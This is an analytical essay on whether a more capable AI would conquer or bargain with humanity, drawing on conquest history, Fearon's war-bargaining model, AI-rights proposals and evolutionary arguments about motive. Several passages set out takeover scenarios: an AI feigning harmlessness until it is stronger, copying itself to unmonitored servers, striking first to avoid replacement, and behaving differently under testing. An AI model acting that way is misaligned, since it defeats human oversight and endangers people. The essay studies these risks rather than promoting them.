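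The Mamluks who seized power in Egypt in 1250 needed almost none of what Cortés needed. They already had the best weapons in the country, knew how its government worked and were inside the sultan's camp. The previous sultan had trained them to be loyal to him, but that loyalty did not pass to his son. A developer who trains an AI to serve one company or government might have a similar problem if control changes hands.

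But the boys al-Salih bought as soldiers already had the ordinary human wish for safety and status, and his son threatened both. AI developers don't start with a person who already has such wishes. They have much more influence over how a system behaves than any sultan had over his soldiers, though they may understand the result less well. Most Egyptians also survived the change of rulers without much trouble, because the Mamluks lived off taxes on their farming. In 1260 the Mamluks defeated a Mongol army that might otherwise have invaded Egypt.

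The Mamluks are as cherry-picked an example as Cortés. Muslim rulers relied on slave soldiers for about a thousand years, with varied results. The janissaries, the Ottoman sultans' slave infantry, deposed several sultans but never replaced the dynasty, and a sultan destroyed them in 1826.

### What carries over to AI

Divided defenders would probably help an AI as much as they helped Cortés. Governments and companies compete with one another, and each may regard a rival's AI as a bigger threat than its own. The Tlaxcalans similarly judged the Aztecs a bigger threat than the Spanish, which was reasonable given what they knew. An AI wouldn't need to defeat humanity if it could make itself useful to one side of an existing quarrel.

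A hostile AI would also need human helpers, at least until it could do physical work itself. It could pay them, persuade them or give them instructions as their employer's software. The siege of Tenochtitlan suggests that their support would depend on whether the AI seemed to be winning. Allies who left the Spaniards after one lost battle came back once the Spaniards seemed to be winning. An AI could therefore lose much of its help after an early public failure, or gain more after an early success.

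Unfamiliar methods work best the first time. Atahualpa was the first emperor in Peru to meet people like Pizarro, and no government has dealt with a hostile AI more capable than its own experts. But people today are in a better position than Atahualpa was, because they have been discussing this danger for decades and can test an AI before giving it any power. They can run a hundred copies of it in isolation and watch what each does when offered a chance to seize power, which Atahualpa could not do with Pizarro. These tests have limits, since a capable enough system might notice that it was being tested and behave differently.

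The Spaniards' immunity to smallpox is only a partial analogy for AI. Software can't catch human diseases, so an engineered pandemic would spare it but kill the people who run its power stations. Cortés's men, by contrast, could eat Mexican maize, and ships kept bringing more soldiers from Cuba and Spain. An AI can copy itself far faster than Spain could send men, but each copy needs chips and electricity, which people control at the start.

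## When unequal power leads to war and when to a settlement

Premise 4 of the argument from conquest is that force would serve an AI better than a settlement. Because fighting destroys lives and resources, even very unequal sides usually have some deal that both would prefer to fighting, so a defender of the premise has to explain why they would fail to reach it. Political scientists have long asked why states fail to reach such deals, and many start from a model by James Fearon.

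### Fearon's bargaining model

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) shows that, under very broad conditions, there is a peaceful deal that both sides would prefer to war. He therefore disputes the common view that rational leaders fight because no such deal exists.

Suppose A and B dispute something they can divide, such as land, with a total value of 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and B does with probability 1 − p. A also suffers losses of cA from the fighting, and B suffers losses of cB. On average, A gets p − cA from a war and B gets 1 − p − cB.

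Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1, A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cause them losses of cA and cB. A prefers any share above p − cA to fighting. B prefers any deal that leaves it more than 1 − p − cB, which means A's share must be below p + cB. Both sides prefer any division between those two points to war. This range is cA + cB wide, so a deal exists whenever war causes losses. If the sides are evenly matched and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, A could get anything from 0.4 to 0.6.

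Now let A be an AI that would win a war with probability 0.95. War would reduce the AI's payoff by 0.02 and that of humans, as side B, by 0.30. The AI prefers any share above 0.93 to war. Humans would get 0.05 − 0.30 = −0.25 from a war, which is worse than handing over everything. Both sides therefore prefer any deal that gives the AI between 0.93 and 1 to war. Peace is possible, but humans would keep at most 7% and perhaps nothing.

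Unequal power alone does not cause war in this model. It affects how the two sides divide things, and they can settle on a very unequal division without fighting. In June 1940 the Soviet Union massed a huge army on the borders of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania and sent them ultimatums. All three gave in, and by August the Soviet Union had annexed them. Giving in spared lives and buildings at first, but the three countries lost their independence, and many of their people later lost their lives. A peaceful settlement with an AI could dispossess humans in the same way.

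Seven per cent of a much larger total might still be a lot. If an AI made the world's resources twenty times as valuable, 7% of them would be worth 1.4 times everything humans have now. Whether humans would get that much and keep it depends on what happens after the deal.

### Private information

In Fearon's view, rational leaders miss such deals for essentially two reasons. One is that they have private information about their own strength and a reason to misrepresent it. The other is a commitment problem, where one side can't trust the other to keep the deal.

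Suppose the AI in the example knows it has a 0.95 chance of winning, but humans put that chance at 0.5. Humans will offer at most 0.5 + 0.30 = 0.80, and the AI will accept no less than 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93. In general, no deal is possible when A's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of that same chance by more than the total cost of war. The AI could tell humans how strong it is, but a weak AI that was bluffing would say the same. It could prove its strength by revealing how it would attack, but humans would then fix the weakness it had found.

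In 1939 the Soviet Union also demanded land near Leningrad and a naval base from Finland. Finland refused, although it had under 4 million people and the Soviet Union had about 170 million. Soviet leaders expected a quick victory, but the war lasted three and a half months and killed well over 100,000 of their soldiers. Finland then gave up about a tenth of its territory but stayed independent, while its Baltic neighbours, which had given in to Soviet demands, lost their independence.

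States disagree about their relative strength far more often than they go to war, and they often settle despite the disagreement. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are therefore necessary for war but not sufficient, and that when they are present, chance determines whether a particular dispute becomes a war. If he is right, Fearon's model can help identify conditions that would make a war between humans and AI more likely, but it can't predict whether one would happen.

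Powell (2006) argues that misjudgement is also a poor explanation for long wars, because fighting shows both sides how strong they are. He thinks commitment problems explain more. They also explain why sides fight over things they can't divide, as control of humanity's future might be. In principle, two sides could avoid a war over an indivisible prize by drawing lots, with odds that matched their chances of winning the war. But whoever lost the draw would have no reason to accept the result.

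### When one side is getting stronger

Some concessions make the next demand harder to resist. The Baltic states let the Soviet Union station troops on their soil in the autumn of 1939, and by the following June they could hardly have fought back. Finland had reason to fear the same outcome if it gave up land it needed for its defence. A Soviet promise to ask for nothing more would have been worth little, because no one could have enforced it.

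The same problem arises when one side grows stronger without any concession from the other. Suppose humans and an AI divide resources worth 1 in each of two years and care about both years equally. The AI would win a war with probability p₁ this year and a higher probability p₂ next year. A war this year decides who gets the resources in both years, and each side suffers the damage from fighting only once. If there is no war this year, the AI will use its greater strength next year to leave humans with only what they could expect to get by fighting then.

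If humans attack this year, they can expect 2(1 − p₁) − cB. If they wait, the most they can get this year is 1, the whole amount, and next year they get 1 − p₂ − cB. Attacking is better for them when

2(1 − p₁) − cB > 1 + (1 − p₂) − cB

which simplifies to p₂ > 2p₁.

If the AI's chance of winning rises from 0.3 this year to 0.7 next year, humans expect 1.4 − cB from attacking now and at most 1.3 − cB from waiting, so they attack. Even offering them everything it has this year wouldn't be enough to stop them. The AI would also have to promise them a generous share next year, when it would have both the power and the incentive to break the promise.

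Losses from war do not affect this result because humans lose that amount either way, by fighting now or by accepting worse terms later. If humans could bargain well enough to hold the AI to the minimum it would accept next year, they would attack only if p₂ exceeded 2p₁ by more than the two sides' combined losses from war. In this example p₂ exceeds 2p₁ by only 0.1, so humans would not attack if the combined losses were greater than that.

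Whether humans attack also depends on how long the two sides will be dividing resources and how quickly the AI's chances of winning a war rise. If they were dividing resources for ten years instead of two, even a jump in the AI's chances from 0.3 to 0.34 after the first year would make humans attack, because they would face nine years of worse terms. But the AI's chances could rise to 0.7 without a war if the rise took six years and started slowly, because the AI could then compensate humans each year for what they were about to lose.

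### Why humans might attack first

In this example the humans start the war, because they are strongest at the beginning, when they still control the chips and the electricity, and they can see their advantage shrinking. They could attack by deleting the system, retraining it or banning the next one. These steps are all legal and fairly easy today, and they might not look much like war. An AI that expects to be stronger next year has an interest in avoiding a fight and looking harmless until then. But if it expects humans to attack, it may strike first.

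A single AI system can also be the side in decline. Bengio and colleagues point out that a system might act against people urgently if it wants to preserve itself and knows that a newer version will soon replace it. It might act even if its plan could easily fail, because a 5% chance of success is better than none. To keep the peace with such a system, people would have to offer it something it valued more than that chance.

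Historians have blamed several wars on fear of a rising rival, including the war between Athens and Sparta and Germany's decision to fight in 1914. But many shifts in power pass peacefully. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the four years when it alone had nuclear weapons, and Britain let the United States overtake it. In the model, a victory also ends the dispute for good. But after Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from getting the bomb, Iraq responded with a larger, secret weapons programme. A crackdown on the AI systems that governments know about might similarly drive others into hiding.

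### Do equal or unequal states fight more?

Most statistical studies find that war is more common between states of roughly equal power than between very unequal ones. Stuart Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) examined pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 and found that war was less likely when one had an overwhelming advantage. A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler's *The War Ledger* (1980) looked at the most powerful states and found that major wars broke out only when a challenger was overtaking its rival, and in only about half of those cases.

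These findings fit the model. When one side is obviously stronger, the two sides are less likely to disagree about who would win, and the weaker one tends to give in. The findings also count against the simple claim that a large capability gap leads to war.

However, the studies count wars, not what the weaker side loses, so they record the annexation of the Baltic states as peace. The usual lists of pairs of countries also include only recognised states, which leaves out most colonial conquests, such as Britain's conquest of the Aboriginal Tasmanians. The data are therefore sparsest for the most unequal pairs.

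Powell argued in earlier work that the risk of war depends less on the balance of power than on the mismatch between each side's power and what it already has. Two equally powerful states are more likely to fight if one holds 90% of the land than if each holds half. A state with 90% of the power and 90% of the land has little reason to demand more. By this reasoning, AI would be dangerous well before it became stronger than people, because it would start out owning nothing.

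A side's chance of winning also doesn't depend only on its resources. Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001) studied wars since 1800 in which one side had at least five times the other's power, measured by population and armed forces. The weaker side won about 30% of them, and more than half of those fought after 1950. The stronger side was often fighting far from home for something it could do without. Humans could hope to win in the same way only if the AI had less at stake than they did.

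### Conquest since 1945

Large states used to take over small ones often. In *State Death* (2007), Tanisha Fazal counted about 50 states that lost their independence through violence after 1816, nearly all before the end of the Second World War. Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990 and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 were exceptions, and an international coalition drove Iraq out within months.

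Dan Altman shows in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) that conquest continued after 1945, but on a smaller scale. Attempts to take over whole countries became rare, but attempts to take parts of them remained much more common than earlier researchers had thought. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then occupied a large territory. Since then, they have more often seized a small area quickly and hoped that the other side would not go to war over it. They tend to choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison. Even so, these seizures lead to war often enough to make conquest one of its leading causes. In an earlier study of the century after 1918, Altman found more than a hundred such seizures but only about a dozen cases in which a state gained territory by openly threatening the state that held it.

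Small countries today survive even though they are still much weaker than large ones. Costa Rica, for example, hasn't had an army since 1948. They survive partly because conquest has become riskier and less rewarding: other states may punish the conqueror, the population may resist for years, and much of a modern country's wealth is in skills and trade that an invasion would ruin. People also came to regard conquest as wrong. The decline of conquest is therefore good evidence that a wide gap in power can last for decades without it. But most of these protections depend on the conqueror needing the population or fearing other states. An AI that wanted the land and had no use for the people might have neither reason to hold back.

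Altman's findings also suggest that an AI would be unlikely to begin with an ultimatum. A state that makes a demand gives the other side time to prepare. An AI that copied itself onto a few unmonitored servers, and later onto a few more, would follow the pattern that has worked best for states since 1945.

### Goldstein's case that AI and humanity could go to war

The philosopher Simon Goldstein applied Fearon's model to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). He considers AI systems that have goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. He leaves out far stronger systems because the model doesn't apply when one side is vastly more powerful, as when people step on anthills. The AI side could be one system, many copies of a system, or a union of different systems, and the war could be a civil war inside an existing state.

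Goldstein expects poor information about each side's chance of winning to be a bigger problem between humans and AI than it is between states. Tests of AI systems typically measure the percentage of questions answered correctly, and nobody knows how to turn that into a chance of winning a war. There has also never been a war between humans and AI to learn from. Such a war might involve new weapons and be fought mainly over data and networks.

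He recognises that the two sides might still agree, since they might be equally unsure. But he thinks they would probably analyse the evidence differently, and that people would be overconfident. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool won't see anything to bargain with and will in effect put the chance of a human victory at 100%. This last point seems the strongest, because it needs no assumption about how AI systems reason.

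His argument about power shifts follows the two-year example. AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they may begin to improve themselves. Sudden gains are the most dangerous because they leave no time for compensation. It is uncertain how common they are. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests, and that the underlying performance had improved smoothly. But smooth improvement can still shift power suddenly if a system that fails at the last step of an attack one month succeeds at it the next.

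Goldstein also identifies two disputes in which any compromise would shift power, as territory did for Finland. One is whether people may keep an off switch, because an AI that accepts one becomes weaker in every later negotiation. The other is whether an AI may improve itself, because even a limited right to do so would shift some power to the AI.

Goldstein then asks what would keep such a war within limits. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that enemies often observe obvious limits without agreeing on them. They may spare cities, stay behind a river or leave poison gas unused, because each side expects the other to do the same. Goldstein models this as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and only 0.1 if both fight without limits. A side that holds back alone gets nothing, so each needs to be confident that the other will hold back too.

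That confidence usually comes from symmetry, because each side can bomb the other's cities if its own are bombed. An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory, and its computers may be inside human cities. But the contrast is less complete than Goldstein suggests. Large data centres and power stations are expensive, easy to find and slow to replace, so an AI that depended on them would have something like cities to lose.

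Some of his remedies are straightforward, such as measuring AI capabilities better and limiting how fast they grow. Others try to create the missing symmetry. People might give AI systems their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, or publish a list pairing each human city with a group of AI computers that people would destroy if the city were destroyed. A territory might help contain a war, but it would also give the AI a base that people did not control. He also proposes that AI systems take part in democratic government, since democracies almost never fight one another, though that record comes entirely from states run by humans.

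### Property and contracts for AI

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein look for a way to make peace pay. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, begin with the present legal position, in which an AI is its developer's property. The developer has every reason to delete or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own, and the system has every reason to prevent that. They represent the situation with these payoffs:

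| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side holds back, and 1,000 instead of nothing if it attacks. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by holding back. A treaty wouldn't help, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

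Salib and Goldstein think that a right not to be deleted would do little good either, because it would benefit the AI only by taking something from humans, who would be tempted to withdraw the right later. They propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue when harmed, which companies already have. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for some computing time. A court can enforce a small deal like that, and both sides gain from it.

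In their model, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful attack, so both do better by continuing to trade.

This result depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. With their numbers, that is true only if the discount is below 0.06% per exchange. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, and peace is never worth more than a successful attack. A side that expects the arrangement to collapse soon would discount by much more than 0.06%. Trade also doesn't remove the danger of war through mistrust, as they acknowledge, since a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking.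 They suggest granting the rights early, before AI is dangerous, to show that people mean to cooperate.

Trade also has to remain useful to the AI. Salib and Goldstein base their case for this on comparative advantage, but they add that much depends on what the AI is short of. Suppose it wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of chips, it would gain by paying people to maintain its servers, because people don't need chips to do that work. If it is short of energy, it would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve, because they use energy too.

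There is some evidence that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research by Saumitra Jha, who found less violence between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities where the two groups had a long history of trading. In an experiment by Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were among each other's most important trading partners.

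The most obvious risk is that an AI could use its property to become stronger. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, and would punish violations severely. They reply to critics that conflict is practically certain without rights, so granting them can at worst delay it. They derive this near-certainty from the payoffs in the table, which they chose themselves. If people could keep control of such a system in other ways, giving it property might create a new danger.

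They also suggest making war more damaging to the AI, for example with a system that would cripple advanced chip production in an emergency. In the unequal example of Fearon's model, if the AI's cost of war rose from 0.02 to 0.20, the most that humans could keep would rise from 7% to 25%, even though they would be no more likely to win.

### Deals without a balance of power

Bengio and colleagues doubt that mutually useful arrangements survive a large imbalance of power. They expect any deal with an AI that wants to preserve itself to hold only until the AI is strong enough to take over. They argue that agreements between humans tend to work when neither side can be sure of winning. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each knows the other could destroy it, but that peace ends if one finds a reliable way to destroy the other first. The researchers conclude that people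 should either not build superintelligent agents or first find a way to make them safe by design.

Salib and Goldstein partly agree. They say an AI would have no reason to cooperate with people if it could defeat them while losing almost nothing and had nothing to gain from trading with them. But they think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point. The disagreement is mostly about how long that would take, and whether people could use the time to become safer.

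In Fearon's model, peace does not require a balance of power, as the case with p = 0.95 shows. But the model supports a version of the warning by Bengio and colleagues. As the AI's chance of winning approaches 1 and its losses from fighting approach 0, the most that humans can keep in a settlement approaches nothing, so it hardly matters whether the AI fights or negotiates.

Small countries such as Costa Rica show that a weak party can be safe beside much stronger ones, but usually because other strong parties would object to an attack. Several competing AI systems might protect people in a similar way, if each would rather leave people alone than see a rival take what people have. But the systems might instead agree to divide it among themselves, as Russia, Prussia and Austria did with Poland in the late eighteenth century. Those three were wary of one another's strength, and dividing Poland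 preserved the balance between them.

### Where the model may not fit AI

Fearon wrote about states, and several of his assumptions are doubtful for AI. His model assumes two sides that each act as a single decision-maker. Humanity has never acted that way, and some people would probably side with an AI, as the Tlaxcalans did with Cortés. AI systems might be just as divided, or copies of one system might cooperate better than the members of any government can.

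The model also treats a guaranteed 7% of the world's resources as equal in value to a 7% chance of getting all of them, but humans don't value the two equally. If people needed 10% of the world's resources to survive, an offer of 7% would be worthless to them, so they would fight even with a 5% chance of winning. An AI's attitude to risk could be even stranger. An AI that got little benefit from extra resources once it had plenty would prefer a safe deal to a gamble, while one whose goal required the whole planet would get nothing from a compromise.

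Whether an AI would want that much depends on whether its goals give it reasons to seek power. Fearon's model assumes that a dispute already exists, so it can't show that an AI would have the motive in premise 3.

An AI might be able to make credible promises more easily than a state can. A government can't show anyone its future intentions, but an AI is a file that people can copy, study and test. If researchers learned to read from that file whether a system would keep its promises, an AI could prove that it was trustworthy. At present they can't do this reliably, and a system could replace or retrain itself after the inspection. People would find it even harder to prove that they would keep their side of a deal, since an AI can't inspect the next government or the next owner of the company that runs it.

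## The objection that AI did not evolve to compete

Fearon's model takes a motive for conflict as given. Past conquerors plainly had one, but according to the evolutionary objection they owed it to an ancestry that AI doesn't share. The objection has five steps:

1. Organisms that failed to keep themselves alive, or lost out on scarce food, land and mates, left fewer descendants.
2. Living things therefore have drives to survive, and often to dominate rivals, because natural selection favoured ancestors that had them.
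3. Intelligence is a separate trait. It helps an animal get what it wants but doesn't determine what it wants.
4. AI systems get their intelligence from training, not from natural selection.
5. So an AI could be far more intelligent than people and still lack the motive behind past conquests.

Someone who makes this objection can accept premise 1 of the argument from conquest, however large the capability gap, and still reject premise 3, the motive. Samuel Butler anticipated the idea in his 1863 letter. In a passage quoted in The Wire's *thinking intelligently about machine intelligence*, he imagined superior machines without jealousy or avarice and wrote that "ambition will never torture them", though he still expected them to rule.

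### Intelligence without ambition

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), thinks the argument from conquest confuses intelligence with motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, so the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. In humans, he writes, "reasoning comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources", because natural selection is a competitive process. He knows of no law that makes every intelligent system a megalomaniac.

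The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made much the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They compare intelligence to horns and claws, which can help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. They suggest that people link intelligence with dominance because our ancestors were often violent primates who used their intelligence to dominate. An AI never needed a survival instinct, they argue, so its intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

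People who worry about AI also separate intelligence from motive. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. If so, an AI could be highly intelligent without being either ambitious or kind.

This weakens Pinker's reply to the Midas problem of badly stated goals. He calls such stories self-refuting because they assume people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and an AI clever enough to rewire brains but stupid enough to misunderstand its instructions. He also says that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence. But by his own account, an AI told to control the water behind a dam could understand that nobody wants the town below to flood, and not care. It can balance the townspeople's safety against the water level only if their safety is already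 one of its goals.

### Organisms and products

Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, asks why living things want anything at all. An organism constantly rebuilds its own parts, a process called autopoiesis, and dies if its supply of food or energy stops. Natural selection therefore favoured organisms with mechanisms that steered them towards what kept them alive and away from what didn't. For example, an animal that spits out bitter berries avoids poison. Heylighen borrows the term "vicarious selector" for such a mechanism, because it prevents harmful behaviour that natural selection would otherwise eliminate by killing the animal. Bacteria have a simple version, changing direction when they sense that food is getting scarcer. Hunger, pain and fear guide humans in a similar way.

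Organisms also had to compete for supplies, which favoured those that took as much as they could and kept others away. Heylighen traces both pecking orders and human struggles for wealth and thrones to this competition.

An AI, by contrast, makes things for others, such as answers to questions. If its electricity failed, a language model would do nothing to restore it, because the data centre and its staff maintain the supply. Its goals come from its users, and developers keep the versions that users find helpful. Heylighen therefore expects AI to be submissive, and he worries more about flattery. Chatbots have encouraged people's delusions and suicidal thoughts by going along with whatever they said.

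His contrast works well for a chatbot that waits for a question, but engineers also design products to keep themselves running. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger before the battery runs flat. Engineers gave it that behaviour, without any evolutionary competition, because it makes the cleaner more useful. Bengio and colleagues note that the leading AI companies now want to build agents that plan and act by themselves on almost any task a person can do. Customers might well prefer such an agent to keep working through a power cut.

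### Dominance among animals

Dominance-seeking varies widely among intelligent animals, as step 3 would predict. Zador and LeCun cite female Asian elephants, which live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, although the males fight over mates. Shermin de Silva and colleagues (2017) likewise found only weak dominance relations among female Asian elephants in a Sri Lankan park, while female African savannah elephants have clear hierarchies based on age. The researchers had expected a difference because the Sri Lankan park has a richer and steadier food supply, which leaves less to compete for.

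Chimpanzees and bonobos are an even better comparison, because they are closely related and roughly equal in intelligence. Michael Wilson and colleagues (2014) collected records from 18 chimpanzee communities and four bonobo communities. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees, some only inferred or suspected, and a single suspected killing by bonobos. Hens have strict pecking orders and ants fight wars, though neither has much intelligence.

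Zador and LeCun also suggest that dominance-seeking depends more on testosterone than on intelligence. But the hormone's effect in humans looks small. A 2020 meta-analysis by Shawn Geniole and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.05 between people's usual testosterone level and their aggression, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Zador and LeCun add that people who seek power are rarely the smartest. That may be literally true, but in Sweden the typical head of a large company scored in the top fifth of the population on military tests of cognitive ability. Intelligence seems to help people get power, whether or not it makes them want it.

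The animal evidence supports the idea that intelligence and dominance are separate. It can't show what an intelligent agent without any survival instinct would do, because every animal has one, even the bonobo, which may be gentler than the chimpanzee but still flees from leopards.

Step 2 also needs care, because natural selection has produced altruism as well as selfishness. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* describes natural selection as brutally competitive by default, with altruism evolving only under certain conditions. Those conditions are common enough that mammals nurse their young and worker bees die defending the hive. Humans inherited a capacity for sympathy along with their ambition, and it sometimes restrained conquest. Bartolomé de Las Casas, a Spanish colonist who had been given native labourers in the Caribbean, gave them up and spent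 the next fifty years campaigning against the mistreatment of native people. An AI with no evolutionary past would lack this inherited sympathy as well as the inherited ambition.

### What conquerors wanted

Pinker traces the desire to dominate to a circuit in the primate brain, but conquerors also had motives that chimpanzees don't have. Bernal Díaz, who fought under Cortés, wrote that his comrades had died to serve God and the king, to bring light to people in darkness, and to get rich. From 1513, Spanish commanders were supposed to read native people a document telling them to accept the Church and the crown or face war. They often read it in a language their listeners didn't understand.

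Later colonisers also talked of duty. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) describes how Europeans judged other peoples too unintelligent to govern themselves and concluded that taking over their lands was legitimate or even an obligation. Cave treats this as an ideology used to justify conquest. It is hard to say how often it was also a sincere motive, though some missionaries believed in their work enough to die for it.

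Many of the people who did the fighting fought because they were ordered to or needed the money. Hundreds of the men in the line that crossed Tasmania in 1830 were convicts, who had little choice. The East India Company, a British trading firm, conquered much of India with an army of mostly Indian soldiers, who fought for pay. Its directors in London often told their officials to stop conquering territory, because wars were bad for profits.

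Natural selection explains this only indirectly. It made people like comfort and status, and made them ready to learn from others and obey them. Whether they then fought for a king, a faith or a salary depended on their society.

An AI without a drive to dominate could also take part in a conquest if it obeyed someone who had one. The submissive AI that Heylighen describes would be well suited to this. Zador and LeCun accept the danger, and say that at worst armies of superintelligent robots might fight a world war under human command. That would be a conquest by people using AI, not by a hostile AI, but the difference might matter little to the losing side.

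### Where else a motive could come from

Even if the first four steps are right, step 5 doesn't follow. Birds fly because natural selection favoured wings, but aeroplanes fly without having evolved. Natural selection also gave humans language and reasoning, and engineers have since produced a good deal of both by other means. Anyone who infers that AI lacks ambition because it didn't evolve has to explain why evolution is necessary for ambition but not for intelligence.

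The objection therefore also needs the claim that nothing in the making of AI would produce a similar motive. Heylighen makes this claim explicitly. He recognises that training resembles selection, since it strengthens successful responses and weakens unsuccessful ones, but he points out that success here means pleasing users or predicting text correctly, not surviving at someone else's expense. This is a much better argument than the bare fact that AI didn't evolve, because it concerns what training rewards. It would weaken if AI systems came to compete for survival.

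People could also deliberately give an AI the motive. Bengio and colleagues mention people who would be happy to see AI replace humanity, and well-meaning people who want a more human-like companion and might give it a wish to keep existing. If intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it, as Zador and LeCun say, those goals could include this motive.

Bengio and colleagues expect an AI to want to preserve itself mainly because of instrumental convergence, a thesis that Heylighen also rejects. Their worry that AI might learn human motives from human writing bears more directly on the evolutionary objection.

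### Motives learned from human text

Developers train a language model to predict how text continues, and people wrote much of that text. Bengio and colleagues, like Russell, expect such a model to pick up the writers' goals as well as their grammar and facts, and they count self-preservation and power-seeking among those goals. Natural selection would then have shaped the AI indirectly, through the people whose writing it was trained on.

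On this view, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, and the context influences which one it imitates. Developers try to keep it in the role of a helpful assistant, but they can't foresee every situation, and users have repeatedly found prompts that make models drop the role. Bengio and colleagues add that even ordinary human failings could be dangerous in a system that ran many copies of itself.

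An AI that plays an ambitious character while it has access to email and a bank account can do real harm, even if imitating ambition isn't the same as having it. Its emails and payments would be real, unlike the murder an actor commits when he plays Macbeth.

Heylighen answers that models learn human values from the same texts. Authors usually write what readers will find morally acceptable, so public documents rarely contain plans for murder and often condemn it. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will continue with something like "morally wrong", because that is what people write. He applies this to Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. He says a language model designing a paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training text, except perhaps commentaries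 on the thought experiment itself, would make that a plausible next step.

Pinker argues that AI is safe because intelligence comes without goals, whereas Heylighen argues that it is safe largely because its knowledge comes mixed with human values. The two arguments cannot simply be combined, because if AI learns human values from the same texts as its knowledge, it may also learn some human ambition.

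Heylighen would reply that models don't learn these motives in equal measure. People condemn cruelty in writing more often than they recommend it, and developers then use human feedback to reward the better answers. This probably explains much of why today's chatbots are usually polite and helpful. But the training text also includes war memoirs, advice to princes and many stories in which machines take over the world.

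He overstates his case when he says that unethical continuations are so improbable that a model "will simply not make them". He discusses chatbots that encouraged suicidal users, and he wants guardrails to stop a model from blackmailing a user's boss to save the user's job. Even if only one answer in a million were seriously harmful, a service that gave a billion answers a day would give a thousand harmful ones. A system can also endorse a moral principle without acting on it, as people do when they disapprove of lying but lie to keep a job.

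An experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) partly supports both sides. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws, none of which mentioned power or the future of AI. When the researchers asked the model a set of unrelated questions, it gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the training examples made clear that someone wanted the flawed code for a security class, so it depended on the apparent intention behind the code.

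Researchers at OpenAI later found an internal pattern in the model that helped to cause this effect. In ordinary text, the pattern was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behaviour. The model had apparently learned from human writing how a villain talks, and narrow training made it talk that way. It was only answering questions, not trying to seize anything, but its answers count against the idea that a desire for domination can only come from natural selection.

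### Does the fear come from colonial history?

Some scholars trace the fear to the history of the people who have it. Cave describes a long tradition of treating superior intelligence as a right to rule. Aristotle argued that people who lacked reason were slaves by nature. Europeans later revived the argument to justify their colonies, and supporters of eugenics used intelligence tests to rank people by class and race. Cave suggests that people brought up with this tradition will understandably expect intelligent machines to enslave them. He thinks it also helps to explain why, as the researcher Kate Crawford has observed, the loudest warnings about superintelligence come from affluent white men, who have the most to lose if something else claims to be more intelligent.

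Cave and Dihal find that intelligent machines in films usually look or sound white, even in stories modelled on slave revolts, such as *Blade Runner*. In a summary from the University of Cambridge, Dihal says that white culture can't imagine being taken over by superior beings who resemble the races it has treated as inferior.

The same fear has other explanations. Taipei Times (2023) traces it to Darwin, because once people learned that humans had evolved, they could imagine something superior supplanting them in turn. Cave's own examples include *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play by Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot", in which robots kill almost everyone. Čapek's robots are factory workers, and he wrote the play in Czechoslovakia, which had no colonies and had left the Habsburg Empire two years earlier. Cave's account also fits prominent commentators better than it fits the public, since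 in American surveys women tend to be more worried about AI than men.

Even if Cave is right about where the fear comes from, that wouldn't settle whether AI is dangerous. A retired burglar who fits extra locks to his door may be projecting his past onto his neighbours, but he also knows something about burglary, and whether he needs the locks depends on whether there are burglars nearby. Cave claims only to have made the fear easier to understand, not to have refuted it.

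The origin of a belief does matter when someone offers the belief itself as evidence. If Western audiences would fear intelligent machines whatever the machines were like, then the popularity of the fear is weak evidence about AI, and the case for danger has to rest on other grounds.

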